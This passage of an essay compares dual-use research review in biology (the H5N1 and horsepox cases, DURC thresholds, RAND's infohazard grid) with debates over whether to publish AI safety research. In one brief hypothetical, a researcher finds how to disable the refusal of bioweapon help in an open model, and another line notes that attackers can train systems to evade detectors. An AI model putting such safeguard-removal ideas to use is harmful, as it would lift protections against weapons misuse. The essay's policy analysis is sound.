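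The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper could be misused immediately and doubted that its benefits would arrive soon. The two sides also disagreed about whether the viruses that spread between ferrets were still as deadly as the original strain. Between its two votes, the board received new data from the researchers, unpublished information about the virus and a classified briefing. It may have had good reasons to change its mind, but outsiders could not check all of them.

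### The Dutch export licence

The board's advice did not settle whether Fouchier could publish, because the Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to send his paper abroad. Many scientists called this requirement censorship. According to slides from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, Dutch officials were surprised by the American dispute and convinced that a licence was the only instrument they had.

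Fouchier at first planned to publish without an export licence. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, a report from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP. It was unclear whether export law covered his paper. He applied for the licence under protest, and the government granted it in April 2012.

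*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, but the Dutch government's position delayed Fouchier's for longer (Health Meaning, *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1*, 2017). *Science* published Fouchier's paper in June (Pandemic Information News, *Flu Researcher Ron Fouchier Loses Legal Fight Over H5N1 Studies*, 2013).

Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the appeal court held that there was no case to decide, since Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. The Dutch government was the only body that had threatened to punish a scientist for publishing, and the appeal left open whether it could require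 a licence for this kind of paper.

### The horsepox paper of 2018

In January 2018, the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by researchers at the University of Alberta who had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox was thought to be extinct and is not a significant disease in humans. But it is related to the virus that causes smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Critics feared that the published knowledge would make smallpox easier to recreate. This danger was an information hazard in Bostrom's sense because it came from the knowledge rather than from horsepox escaping the laboratory.

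Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, paid for the horsepox synthesis because it wanted a new smallpox vaccine. The University of Alberta's *Creation of synthetic horsepox virus could lead to more effective smallpox vaccine* (2018) adds that years of earlier grants from Canadian public funders had made the project possible. No US agency funded it, so the DURC policies did not apply.

Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Case Study*, compared the horsepox project with the US rules and found that biosecurity policy, followed exactly as written, would not have covered it even if a federally funded American team had done the work. Recreating an extinct agent was one of the seven effects that triggered review, but only for agents on the government's list, which did not include horsepox. A university's biosafety committee would probably have examined the project for the risk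 of accidents, but it would have considered misuse only if the university had chosen to go beyond federal policy.

Canada regulates laboratories by law rather than through conditions on grants. Since December 2015, facilities that work with human pathogens above the lowest risk level have needed a licence, and research facilities must submit a plan for managing risks, including those of dual-use research. The University of Alberta had submitted such a plan, and David Evans, who led the research, reported contacting the relevant authorities for approval. Canadian oversight therefore applied to the university even though the research was privately funded, but it did not prevent the experiment or the paper.

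Journals decided whether to publish the paper. Some had already rejected it before *PLOS ONE* accepted it, at least partly because of security concerns, according to Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018). *PLOS ONE*'s publisher referred it to a committee of editors and outside experts, who unanimously concluded that it contained no new information specifically enabling someone to make smallpox, and that the benefits, especially for vaccine development, outweighed the risks. Because only one journal had to accept the paper, the one most willing to publish decided the outcome, as in the unilateralist's curse.

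Pandora Report called the committee's reasoning woefully inadequate. It argued that the researchers had overcome several of the obstacles to recreating smallpox, and that the United States already had a safer smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. By contrast, Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, argued that the horsepox paper did not greatly change the likelihood of smallpox returning. He had been the paper's academic editor, so he was defending a decision he had taken part in.

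The researchers themselves, Noyce and Evans (2018), accepted in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that the project was dual-use research of concern, because the knowledge also applied to smallpox. They also argued that synthetic biology could now probably produce any virus. If so, withholding one paper would have achieved less than its critics hoped. The committee may have made the right decision, but it relied on vaccine benefits for which its brief public statement gave no evidence.

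### How often reviewers object

Disputes like these are rare. Rappert collected figures from publishers and from the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder:

| Reviewer | Period | Submissions examined | Flagged for possible misuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | After 2003 | 16,000 | 3 | Extra security review |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | None rejected for this reason |
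| Wellcome Trust | To the end of 2006 | No total given | 3 | None judged a concern on balance |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | No total given | 2 | Both refused on scientific merit |

The microbiology journals flagged about one paper in 5,300, and the Nature group about one in 2,600. Either dangerous papers are rare or editors seldom recognise them, and we cannot tell which from these figures.

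A survey described in *One Study, Two Paths* suggests that many editors were not checking submissions for dual-use risks. David Resnik and colleagues contacted 400 randomly selected life-sciences journals, and 155 replied. Of those, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. Many of the journals may never receive a dangerous paper, so the lack of a policy is not always a failing. The low response rate makes the percentages uncertain.

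Editors seem to reject papers outright on security grounds very rarely, although it happened to the horsepox paper. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* says that editors faced with worrying virus research have almost always published it in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety precautions. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* says that editors have several times persuaded authors to remove or change details. Neither gives a count from which to calculate how often review changes a paper.

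Even less is known about universities. For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), Gillum, Tran and colleagues sent a survey to 1,096 biosafety contacts and received 541 full or partial responses, 520 from people working in the United States. Of the 407 who answered a question about DURC, 126 said that their workplace did research subject to the federal policy, 231 said that it did not, and 50 did not know. These are counts of people, and more than one may work at the same university. The results do not show how many projects committees flagged or what happened to those projects. Rappert considered the lack of information about review outcomes one reason so few concerns come to light.

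### Whether reviewers agree

In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) tested whether reviewers reach the same conclusions about the same project. They recruited 18 experts with experience of assessing biological risks and 49 synthetic biology students. Participants read background papers on up to four real projects from a student competition, answered questions adapted from the US government's guide to dual-use research of concern, and rated each project's risk from 1 to 5. They also chose which of eight precautions to recommend, from extra training to stopping the project. Between 8 and 11 of the experts assessed each project.

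The experts disagreed widely. For two of the projects, their ratings covered four of the five possible scores, and overall their ratings varied at least as much as the students' did. Two experts chosen at random agreed on only 60% of the precautions, barely more than the 58% or so expected if they had each picked precautions at random at the experts' average rate of 2.4 per project.

When experts disagree this much, whether anyone argues for stopping a project could depend on who happens to be on the committee, which may have only five members. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on using insects to protect crops wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts felt the same way, the chance that a committee of five would include none of them is about 24% (0.75⁵). For another project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the same calculation gives about 51%.

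The study probably overstates the disagreement in real reviews. Its participants worked alone and could not question the researchers, whereas committee members can question researchers and discuss projects with each other, and may change each other's minds. Greene and colleagues also chose borderline projects, none of which required committee review under federal policy. Clearly safe or clearly dangerous projects would presumably have produced more agreement, though institutions most need reviewers' judgement in difficult cases.

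Vague rules may add to the inconsistency. In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) analysed a two-day workshop in October 2024 where 45 biosafety officers, researchers and other staff discussed that year's DURC policy. Participants complained that key terms were undefined, and they expected institutions to interpret the same rules differently. The organisers had invited them through professional networks, so their views may not be typical. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) had made a similar criticism of the older rules in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, arguing that the DURC concept had failed to identify clearly which research needed extra scrutiny.

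### The main criticisms and the replies to them

**Review comes too late.** The NSABB made this criticism during the flu dispute, saying that dual-use problems should be identified early in a project, not when a paper is ready for publication. By then, the experiment has already succeeded and the only remaining choice is who may read about it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) proposed that peer reviewers examine some research before it begins, starting with fields whose products might copy themselves in the wild.

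The usual reply is that the DURC policies already moved review earlier. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* concludes that the policies would have covered the H5N1 projects. But early review cannot catch everything. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents reported that they had unexpectedly made mousepox far more lethal. The 2026 policy addresses most of this criticism for federally funded research, because it requires an assessment before funding and requires work to stop after a dangerous unexpected result.

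**Researchers report on themselves.** A scientist has reasons not to flag her own project, since that could delay it or end its funding. Defenders of self-reporting reply that she understands the work best, and that her university and funder check her assessment. Fouchier presented his results openly, and Evans described the horsepox work to a WHO committee more than a year before publication. These cases are weak reassurance, because concealed research would never have become a public dispute. The 2026 rules add audits and heavy penalties, which should discourage dishonesty. They will do less about honest disagreement, and Greene and colleagues' results suggest that an auditor could easily disagree with a conscientious researcher.

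**Privately funded research can escape review.** The horsepox project is the obvious example, and *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) used it to argue for stronger oversight of any research that increases the risk of a pandemic. Some institutions review more than they must. In the 2024 survey, 52% of academic respondents said that their workplace reviewed experiments outside the federal policy's scope, compared with 28% of those at commercial organisations. Voluntary review therefore seems to be least common among companies, where federal funding rules are also least likely to apply. The 2026 policy leaves most of this gap open, since a company with no federal money could repeat the horsepox project without reporting it.

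The 2026 policy answers the criticism that lists miss new risks by dropping the list of agents, which did not cover horsepox. The results from Greene and colleagues suggest that this will make decisions less consistent, because the experts in that study disagreed so much about projects that no list covered. Dropping the list is still reasonable if the new review body publishes enough of its reasoning for universities to learn from its decisions.

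**Review delays useful work.** The flu papers appeared four to six months after the NSABB's first advice, and some experiments stopped for a year. Participants in the WHO meeting thought that the findings could help countries detect a pandemic strain early, so the delay might have led to deaths if such a strain had emerged. The six dissenters on the NSABB argued that the benefits were never that immediate. One could also argue that avoiding a catastrophe justifies a few months' delay, but this is persuasive only if the review makes a catastrophe less likely. The 2026 rules make delays worse, because projects flagged as potentially dangerous must also wait for the new review body.

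## How much harm is enough to restrict a result

Delaying publication is easier to justify if reviewers hold up only results that threaten serious harm. The definitions of "infohazard" and "DURC" set very different thresholds for harm, so they can lead to opposite decisions about the same AI paper.

### What each threshold requires

Bostrom's definition covers any true information that "may" cause harm or enable someone to cause it, so even a slight chance of a minor harm qualifies, whatever the benefits. *Information hazards are risks of harm, not necessarily net harm*, a comment on Convergence Analysis's guide to the term, pointed out that a paper can be an information hazard and still be worth publishing, because the harm might never happen or the benefits might exceed it. The comment suggested that the harm should at least be "notable", but didn't say how large that is. Deciding whether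 to publish an infohazard therefore still requires comparing its potential harm with its benefits.

The 2012 definition of DURC was much more demanding than Bostrom's definition of an information hazard. Reviewers had to be able to foresee that a project would produce something others could directly misapply, and the threat had to be significant and broad. But the DURC definition was no stricter than Bostrom's about likelihood, because it was enough that someone "could" misapply the result, and reviewers did not have to estimate how likely that was.

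For projects with serious possible consequences, the 2026 policy requires independent review if relevant experts expect a listed outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood" (potential DGOF), and bars federal funding if the risk is "substantial" (DGOF). Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*, a law firm's briefing, warned institutions that they would need defensible procedures for telling the two apart. The policy gives no number for either term. If one committee treats a 1% chance as non-trivial and another requires 10%, they will disagree about every project in between.

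Likelihood is also a poor guide without severity. A one-in-10,000 chance of an outbreak that kills 100 million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, while a 50% chance of an accident that kills 100 people amounts to 50. A reviewer who dismissed the outbreak as too unlikely would ignore the far greater expected harm.

### An information hazard of concern

The Meselson Center, the part of RAND that studies biological threats, needed a way to decide which of its own findings to publish. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) started from Bostrom's definition of an information hazard but thought it too broad, since most information could conceivably do harm. They used the language of the DURC policies to define a subset, the "information hazard of concern", as an information hazard that someone could misapply,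 "with no, or only minor, modification", to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences.

Atanda and colleagues call this definition synonymous with DURC, but its wording differs in two useful ways. It does not require that anyone could have reasonably anticipated the result, so it covers discoveries that nobody expected. It also does not mention life-sciences research, which is useful because RAND works on subjects such as AI in biology that the older policies' lists of agents did not cover.

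| Category | Likelihood required | Route to harm | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard (Bostrom) | It "may" happen | Any | Any |
| DURC (2012) | Reviewers can reasonably anticipate the dangerous result | Direct misapplication | Significant and broad |
| Information hazard of concern (Atanda and colleagues) | Someone "could" misapply it | Misapplication with little or no modification | Significant and broad |
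| Potential DGOF (2026) | Experts see a non-trivial likelihood of the outcome | One of seven changes to a biological agent | Significant harm to society |

To apply the definition, a researcher fills in a short form to submit with her proposal, usually in under half an hour. If she expects no information hazard, she answers one question and stops. Otherwise she describes who might exploit the information, how severe the harm could be and what benefits people would lose if she restricted it. She completes a longer form within eight weeks of starting the project, and repeats both forms at the end, before publication. She scores the likelihood of harm from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain) and its consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A 25-square grid gives a recommendation for each pair of scores. For example, if she scores likelihood at 3 and consequences at 2, she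 may do the research but should publish it without the methods or sensitive data.

The grid gives RAND's reviewers an estimate of likelihood and a range of responses, which Bostrom's definition does not provide. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is crude at the extremes. It can put probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same row, although a catastrophe is a hundred times as likely at 1%. They advise reviewers to calculate the expected harm directly for unlikely but grave events. Outside experts may advise on difficult cases, but RAND's managers make the decision.

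### Why biologists cannot simply list the dangerous facts

Lewis and colleagues doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between safe and hazardous biological information. Information about how a common drug works is usually harmless, but it could help someone make a pathogen resistant to that drug. Lewis and colleagues treated the government's lists as a prompt for extra caution and expected some dangerous work to fall outside them.

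How hazardous a fact is depends partly on who might use it. If the likely adversaries are a few highly skilled groups, publishing an easily discovered fact makes little difference, because they probably know it already. If there are many unskilled adversaries, publishing it could help them a great deal, because even an easy discovery may be beyond them. Similarly, publishing a training trick that any leading AI laboratory would soon find helps those laboratories a little and everyone else more.

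Lewis and colleagues also compared a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece matters less when many others are missing and the hardest piece to find matters most. That piece may be a practical skill or a broadly useful technique rather than an experimental result. Information can also make up for something an adversary lacks, as when a more efficient training method makes up for limited computing power. These rules of thumb help a researcher ask better questions than whether a result "may" cause harm, though she still has to guess the answers.

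The cases they examined show how much the worst outcome matters. The 2001 mousepox experiment raised the possibility of a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus, which might threaten civilisation, so they thought the arguments for publishing it had to be stronger. A new type of botulinum toxin, reported in 2013, was more likely to be used for terrorism than to cause a global catastrophe. The scientists who found it withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it.

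Withholding the sequence may have increased the danger, because few other groups could work on a treatment without it. Secrecy also delayed the correction of a mistaken alarm. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium that made the toxin, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

### One result under both tests

Suppose an interpretability researcher, who studies how AI models work internally, finds a better way to trace how a model reaches its answers. She estimates that publishing the method would bring a solution to alignment 10 days closer and dangerous capabilities 3 days closer. Others would find it in 60 days anyway, so she is estimating the effect of everyone having it 60 days early.

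The infohazard vocabulary has no official formula, but the obvious calculation is to weigh the days gained for alignment against the days lost before dangerous AI arrives:

balance = *a* − (*w* × *c*)

Here *a* is how many days sooner alignment arrives, *c* is how many days sooner dangerous capabilities arrive, and *w* is how many days of alignment progress it takes to make up for one day of faster capabilities. If all that matters is which comes first, *w* is 1. The balance is then 10 − 3, or 7 days, and she should publish.

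But she has no means of measuring any of these figures, and quite modest changes reverse the answer:

| Change to the case | *a* | *c* | *w* | Balance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 1 | +7 | Publish |
| The method helps capabilities more than she thought | 10 | 12 | 1 | −2 | Withhold |
| Faster capabilities do more damage per day | 10 | 3 | 10 | −20 | Withhold |
| Alignment researchers would find it in 12 days, others in 60 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | Withhold |
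| Everyone would find it in 6 days | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | Publish |

The last two rows assume that the effects shrink in proportion to the head start from publication. If everyone would find the method sooner on their own, both effects shrink together, so the decision stays the same but matters less. If alignment researchers would find it much sooner than others, publication mainly helps the others.

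The weight is the hardest figure to defend. It may be well above 1, because faster progress in capabilities also leaves less time for other preparations, such as new laws. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a forum post about when to withhold work on aligning current kinds of AI, quotes a model in which Paul Christiano suggested 10 as a reasonable conservative guess. In this case, any weight above about 3.3 favours withholding.

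Christiano's other guesses make ordinary safety research look much less worrying. He estimated that safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of the AI field and advance capabilities about a tenth as much as they would by working on them directly. Multiplying these figures gives a speedup in capabilities of at most 0.01 days for each day of safety progress, compared with 0.3 in the interpretability case. Even with a weight of 10 on the harm, the benefits would be at least ten times as large.

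The researcher's uncertainty matters as well as her best guess. Having the method 60 days early would almost certainly bring dangerous capabilities at most 60 days closer. Suppose there is a one-in-eight chance that it brings them the full 60 days closer, and otherwise it brings them 3 days closer. The average is then slightly over 10 days, and the case for publishing disappears even with a weight of 1. She could easily overlook a one-in-eight chance when estimating the effect.

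She could also choose something between publication and silence, such as sharing the method privately. Suppose this would bring alignment 6 days nearer and capabilities half a day nearer. With a weight of 1, publishing is still better, with a net gain of 7 days compared with 5.5. Private sharing is better once the weight exceeds 1.6. Her colleagues would have to keep the method secret, which Ruthenis's rule would require them to do until they could have found it themselves.

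A DURC committee would never reach this calculation. The current US policy covers only life-sciences research, which it defines, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page, as research on living organisms, viruses or their products. If a government applied the 2012 wording to AI, reviewers might well foresee that the method for tracing a model's reasoning would help developers build more capable models, and they might believe that such models threaten everyone. But the result would still fail the requirement of direct misapplication, as RLHF would, because nobody can hurt people with such a method.

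Even if the method brought dangerous capabilities 300 days nearer, it would not be DURC or an information hazard of concern, because both definitions depend on misapplication.

Suppose the researcher also worked out how to disable the part of a freely available model that makes it refuse to help with biological weapons. Someone could misuse that finding with little modification, so reviewers might call it DURC even if it brought dangerous capabilities no nearer. With this test, reviewers can identify a clear danger of misuse without predicting the future of AI, but they cannot detect the danger that many alignment researchers fear most.

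### Leake's case for silence

Some alignment researchers think nearly every calculation like this should end in withholding. Leake (2024), who co-founded the alignment organisation Orthogonal, argued in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* that basically all ideas about AI are potentially exfohazardous. Leake advised researchers to share their ideas only with trusted colleagues or keep them to themselves.

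The argument starts from the common worry that capabilities research is easier than alignment research and attracts far more people. Speeding up alignment therefore doesn't help if capabilities speed up more. Leake also thought that few results help alignment alone, because a few changes would turn a design for an aligned system into a design for an unaligned one. Alignment researchers may already have more of the ideas they need than their competitors do, in which case publishing an idea mostly helps the competitors, as in the fourth row of the table.

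Some work can be split among many people, but other work has to be done in order because each step depends on the one before. Leake believed that alignment needs more of this sequential work because it is harder. If so, adding researchers later cannot make up for lost years, and postponing powerful AI helps alignment even if withholding results also slows alignment research. This is a reason to make *w* large in the formula.

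Leake allowed no exception for small effects or for ideas already in print, because drawing attention to a known idea can spread it further, and even a tiny contribution in the wrong direction counts. This puts the threshold at zero. One reader asked where that would stop, and whether Alan Turing and Charles Babbage should have kept quiet about computers. Another pointed out that with a threshold of zero, nobody could talk about AI in a group.

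A more damaging reply used rough arithmetic. Suppose ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and both groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities would advance only about 10% faster. If they instead stopped publishing, and this made them half as productive, safety research would advance 50% more slowly.

This comparison leaves out Leake's belief that a day of faster capabilities does more damage than a day of safety research can repair. Christiano's guesses give a way to include it. If safety work advances capabilities a tenth as much as capabilities research does, complete silence would slow capabilities by about 1%. If capabilities progress is weighted ten times as heavily as safety progress, that slowdown is worth 10% of safety progress, still far less than the 50% lost. Silence would be the better policy only if safety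 research advanced capabilities more than half as much as capabilities research does. Leake's supporters cite RLHF as safety work that advanced capabilities a great deal, but one disputed example cannot establish the average. The critic's 50% is also a guess. If silence reduced safety progress by only a quarter, the threshold would fall from a half to a quarter.

Leake later explained in the discussion that the post was meant to make people weigh whether to publish, because many overestimate the value of publishing or never consider the risk. That advice is much easier to accept than the post's title. Our interpretability researcher could follow it and still publish, because on her original figures the method helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

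### Nanda's criticism and a change of mind

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* had earlier made a milder case for caution, urging researchers to consider whether their work would advance capabilities more than alignment or make AI easier to sell. It also raised the possibility that a partly successful alignment technique could lead to suffering on an enormous scale, the "s-risk" of the title. The post recommended something like Conjecture's infohazard policy for work that seemed likely to have any of these effects.

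Its author later added a note withdrawing strong support for the post and endorsing a criticism by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Nanda argued that newcomers greatly overestimate the harm their first papers could do. They become anxious, publish nothing and may leave the field, although their early ideas are usually wrong and unlikely to have much effect. The author admitted having been too new to judge how dangerous a result was, and thought that being determined never to advance capabilities, even indirectly, had held back their own progress.

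Before that change of mind, the author had argued that a simple assessment should take only a few minutes, and that a newcomer could show anything worrying to someone more experienced. The critic replied that the assessment involved "ridiculously hard questions" about distant effects, which even an experienced researcher struggled to answer. Asking a senior colleague also takes courage, and many people would publish less if they had to do it every time. When the author stressed that publication is irreversible, the critic answered that so is almost any internet comment. The size of the likely harm also matters.

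One person's change of mind is weak evidence about the whole field, but the reason for it is persuasive. The calculation in the interpretability case depends on knowing how new a method is, who else is close to finding it and what it would do for a large model. Beginners seldom know any of this. In the discussion of Leake's post, a reader added that people far from the leading laboratories tend to overrate their own insights, and won't discover this if they are too frightened to test them.

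Nanda's criticism does not cover experienced researchers. One commenter, who feared that alignment research had already done serious damage by speeding up AI, agreed with Nanda about beginners but worried about people who had spent years in the field and made progress on its central problems. These researchers also know enough to make better estimates of the harm. Nanda still opposes publishing work that blatantly advances capabilities, so the dispute is mostly about how much doubt should stop a researcher from publishing.

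### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

One of Leake's supporters compared AI research to gain-of-function research on viruses, and thought computer security was the wrong comparison because nobody can yet defend reliably against what AI research makes possible. Shevlane and Dafoe had already examined this question for deliberate misuse in 2020. They noticed that AI researchers often defended publication with arguments from computer security, and examined whether those arguments held for AI.

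They compared what a publication adds for attackers with what it adds for defenders. They considered how well attackers could discover and apply the knowledge, whether attackers would share it with each other, and whether attackers could use a defensive result for their own purposes. For example, someone who learns how a detection system works may learn how to avoid it.

A paper's value to defenders also depends on how many more people start working on a remedy because of it. The greater the potential damage, the more good or harm publication can do. For example, publishing a flaw in a large social network can help or hurt more people than publishing one in a small website.

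The attackers who gain most from a published result are those who could use it but not discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone". It includes even very able attackers if only a handful of people could have had the insight. Releasing working code extends it to less able attackers, and releasing a trained model helps those who could not afford to train one.

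Publishing a result can help attackers far more than defenders. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s, for example, would have helped countries build nuclear weapons without helping anyone survive an attack, because a centrifuge design doesn't help people build shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to be harder to fix than software flaws, because they exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no company can change with a software update. Warning everybody to distrust what they hear or read might also make them stop believing things that are true.

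Automatic detection is only a partial defense. An attacker can train a system to evade a detector, which is a reason not to release the detector. Using even a good detector of artificial voices might require a company to monitor private calls, and the detector would sometimes mistake real voices for artificial ones. The defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, so they may learn less from a publication than attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

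They reached this view from examples, without counting cases, so "significant fraction" could mean many things. The argument is also weaker for AI systems that find software flaws, since the remedy there is again a patch. But it still shows that a researcher cannot defend publication just by pointing out that openness works well in computer security.

The interpretability result has no attackers, so the main model does not apply to it. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggested replacing the attackers in the model with careless users. The laboratories most likely to gain from publication would then be those able to use the method but unlikely to find it within 60 days. Shevlane and Dafoe would consider publication less harmful if careless developers would discover the method privately in that time, but they would not treat the prospect of another research team publishing it first as a reason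 to publish.

### Which mistake each threshold favours

An alarmed researcher who applies the infohazard threshold will tend to withhold harmless work. A committee that applies the DURC threshold will tend to let through work whose harm is indirect, however large. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 AI papers would do serious net harm. A broad test catches 9 of the 10 but also stops 30% of the others, or 297 harmless papers. A narrow test catches only the 2 that someone could directly misuse, and stops about 10 harmless ones.

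The broad test prevents 7 more harmful publications but also stops 287 more harmless ones, or 41 for each extra harmful one. It is the better test only if publishing a harmful paper does, on average, more than 41 times as much damage as losing a harmless one. Someone who thinks a single paper could noticeably raise the chance of human extinction will readily accept that ratio, while someone who expects most harm from AI to be local and repairable will not.

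Lewis and colleagues argued that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger has worse consequences than overestimating it. This is sensible advice about a method for making a pathogen more lethal, but it is less helpful for alignment research, where a withheld paper might have helped prevent the catastrophe its author feared. Lewis and colleagues faced a similar problem with the H5N1 flu papers, because withholding them hindered deliberate misuse but also kept information from people watching for a natural pandemic.

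In practice, the infohazard threshold can favour publication as well as secrecy, because nobody can prove that a researcher's choice of *w* is wrong. A researcher who badly wants to publish can choose a low value, and a frightened one can choose a high value. The DURC threshold is harder to skew in this way because reviewers have to identify a specific misuse. It can still produce false alarms within biology, where the 2026 penalties give scientists a reason to report anything doubtful.

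## Proposals to apply dual-use review to AI research

The DURC rules describe pathogens and toxins, so a committee would have to rewrite them before applying them to AI. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) attempted this for the systems behind chatbots in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. Other writers have kept the review committee but not the DURC list of dangerous effects, and a team at MIRI has drafted an international agreement that would ban some AI research.

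### The DURC categories rewritten for language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis compared language models with synthetic biology, where a registry of standard parts had encouraged people to build biological systems for themselves. People seemed to be starting to build language models for themselves too. Researchers at Stanford had just described one capable model, Alpaca, as "surprisingly small and easy/cheap to reproduce". Nuclear technology seemed a poorer comparison, because uranium and plutonium are rare and governments regulate them heavily. The comparison with biology can hold even though AI systems do not exist in nature, because the H5N1 strains behind the 2011 dispute had not existed in nature either, and creating them had still raised the risk of a pandemic.

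They used a definition of DURC, which they attribute to the Fink report, that covers research with foreseeable results that "could be directly diverted and/or pose a threat" to people's health, the environment, farming or national security. The "and/or" makes this definition considerably broader than the 2012 US policy, which required both direct misapplication and a significant, broad threat. Under their definition, research qualifies if its results could pose a threat of any size, even if nobody diverts them to a harmful use.

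They then reworded the seven effects that the NSABB had listed in 2007:

| Effect in biology | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Helps people to produce persuasive disinformation, deepfakes or stronger cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness | Outpaces defences such as watermarks and fact-checking, and puts errors that are hard to spot into code, legal texts or medical statements |
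| Makes an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Behaves unpredictably, without robust means of control or enough protection against copying |
| Makes an agent easier to spread | Disguises malicious code or intent, and produces harmful text faster than people can check it |
| Changes which hosts an agent infects | Cuts the cost of an attack, so that more people can carry one out |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes professions and whole societies more dependent on AI-generated content |
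| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Leads to new kinds of harm, or applies known attacks in new ways |

Some of these versions stay close to the originals. Software that disguises an attack, for example, is a fair counterpart to a microbe that evades detection. Others change the meaning, as when the category for a pathogen's host range, which concerns who can catch it, becomes one about who can launch an attack.

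A more serious difference is that a biological committee can ask whether a particular experiment is likely to produce one of the seven effects, while most of the reworded categories describe language models in general. A reviewer with a paper on a cheaper way to train them, for example, could tick nearly every category or none.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed that research on powerful generative AI in general, including language models, should count as DURC. They did not define "powerful" or say what about an individual project should trigger a review. Without such criteria, the proposal defeats the category's original purpose of singling out a small share of research. They stressed that the label would not prohibit the work.

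They also did not propose a committee like the IRE. They suggested that voluntary commitments or industry-wide bodies might be enough, but noted that bioethicists disagree about self-regulation. Some think it works if scientists take part in good faith, and others doubt that scientists can judge security risks. AI companies face a further difficulty because they would be judging products they need to promote.

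Their specific recommendations are mostly about models. Developers should use standard benchmarks to test whether a model can be deliberately abused, have independent people look for unintended harm, and publish the results with the model. They should train it on better data and put hidden watermarks in its output, but avoid filtering so heavily that its language becomes sterile. Everyone involved, from the people who select the training data to the final user, should share responsibility, under agreed rules, for any damage. A company about to release a model could act on this advice, but it would be little help to a researcher deciding whether to publish a paper.

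Grinbaum and Adomaitis conceded several problems with applying dual-use review to AI research. Restrictions could stop people from posting models online, and less established teams might struggle to comply. Biologists had received guidance to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", which proved better suited to legal proceedings than to scientific work. People can manipulate an assessment of risks and benefits, and the assessment is lopsided for language models because there are 21 identified types of harm but no good way to quantify the benefits. Reviews rarely look far ahead, so they would miss slow effects on language and culture. DURC rules work mainly through government funding, which the main AI developers do not rely on.

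They still valued the label as a sign of political awareness of how far AI affects society. That benefit is modest, because a label that covers a whole field and requires no review will not change what happens to any particular paper.

### What language researchers do about misuse

Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) began *Thorny Roses* by asking researchers what they already did. The paper covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. From April to June 2022, the team advertised an anonymous 23-question survey on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Only 48 of the 256 participants completed it. The team discarded the other responses, which mostly covered little beyond the opening questions about the participants themselves. Of the 48, 62.5% worked in academia. Nearly all were in Europe or North America, with three in Asia and one in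 Africa.

Most respondents (77%) considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse, respondents most often answered that they did nothing (31.8%). Another 22.7% chose tasks they believed were hard to misuse, but didn't describe how they could tell. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support. Since people who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, the field as a whole may do even less. However, one respondent wrote "Please don't ruin science," so not everyone who finished the survey was sympathetic.

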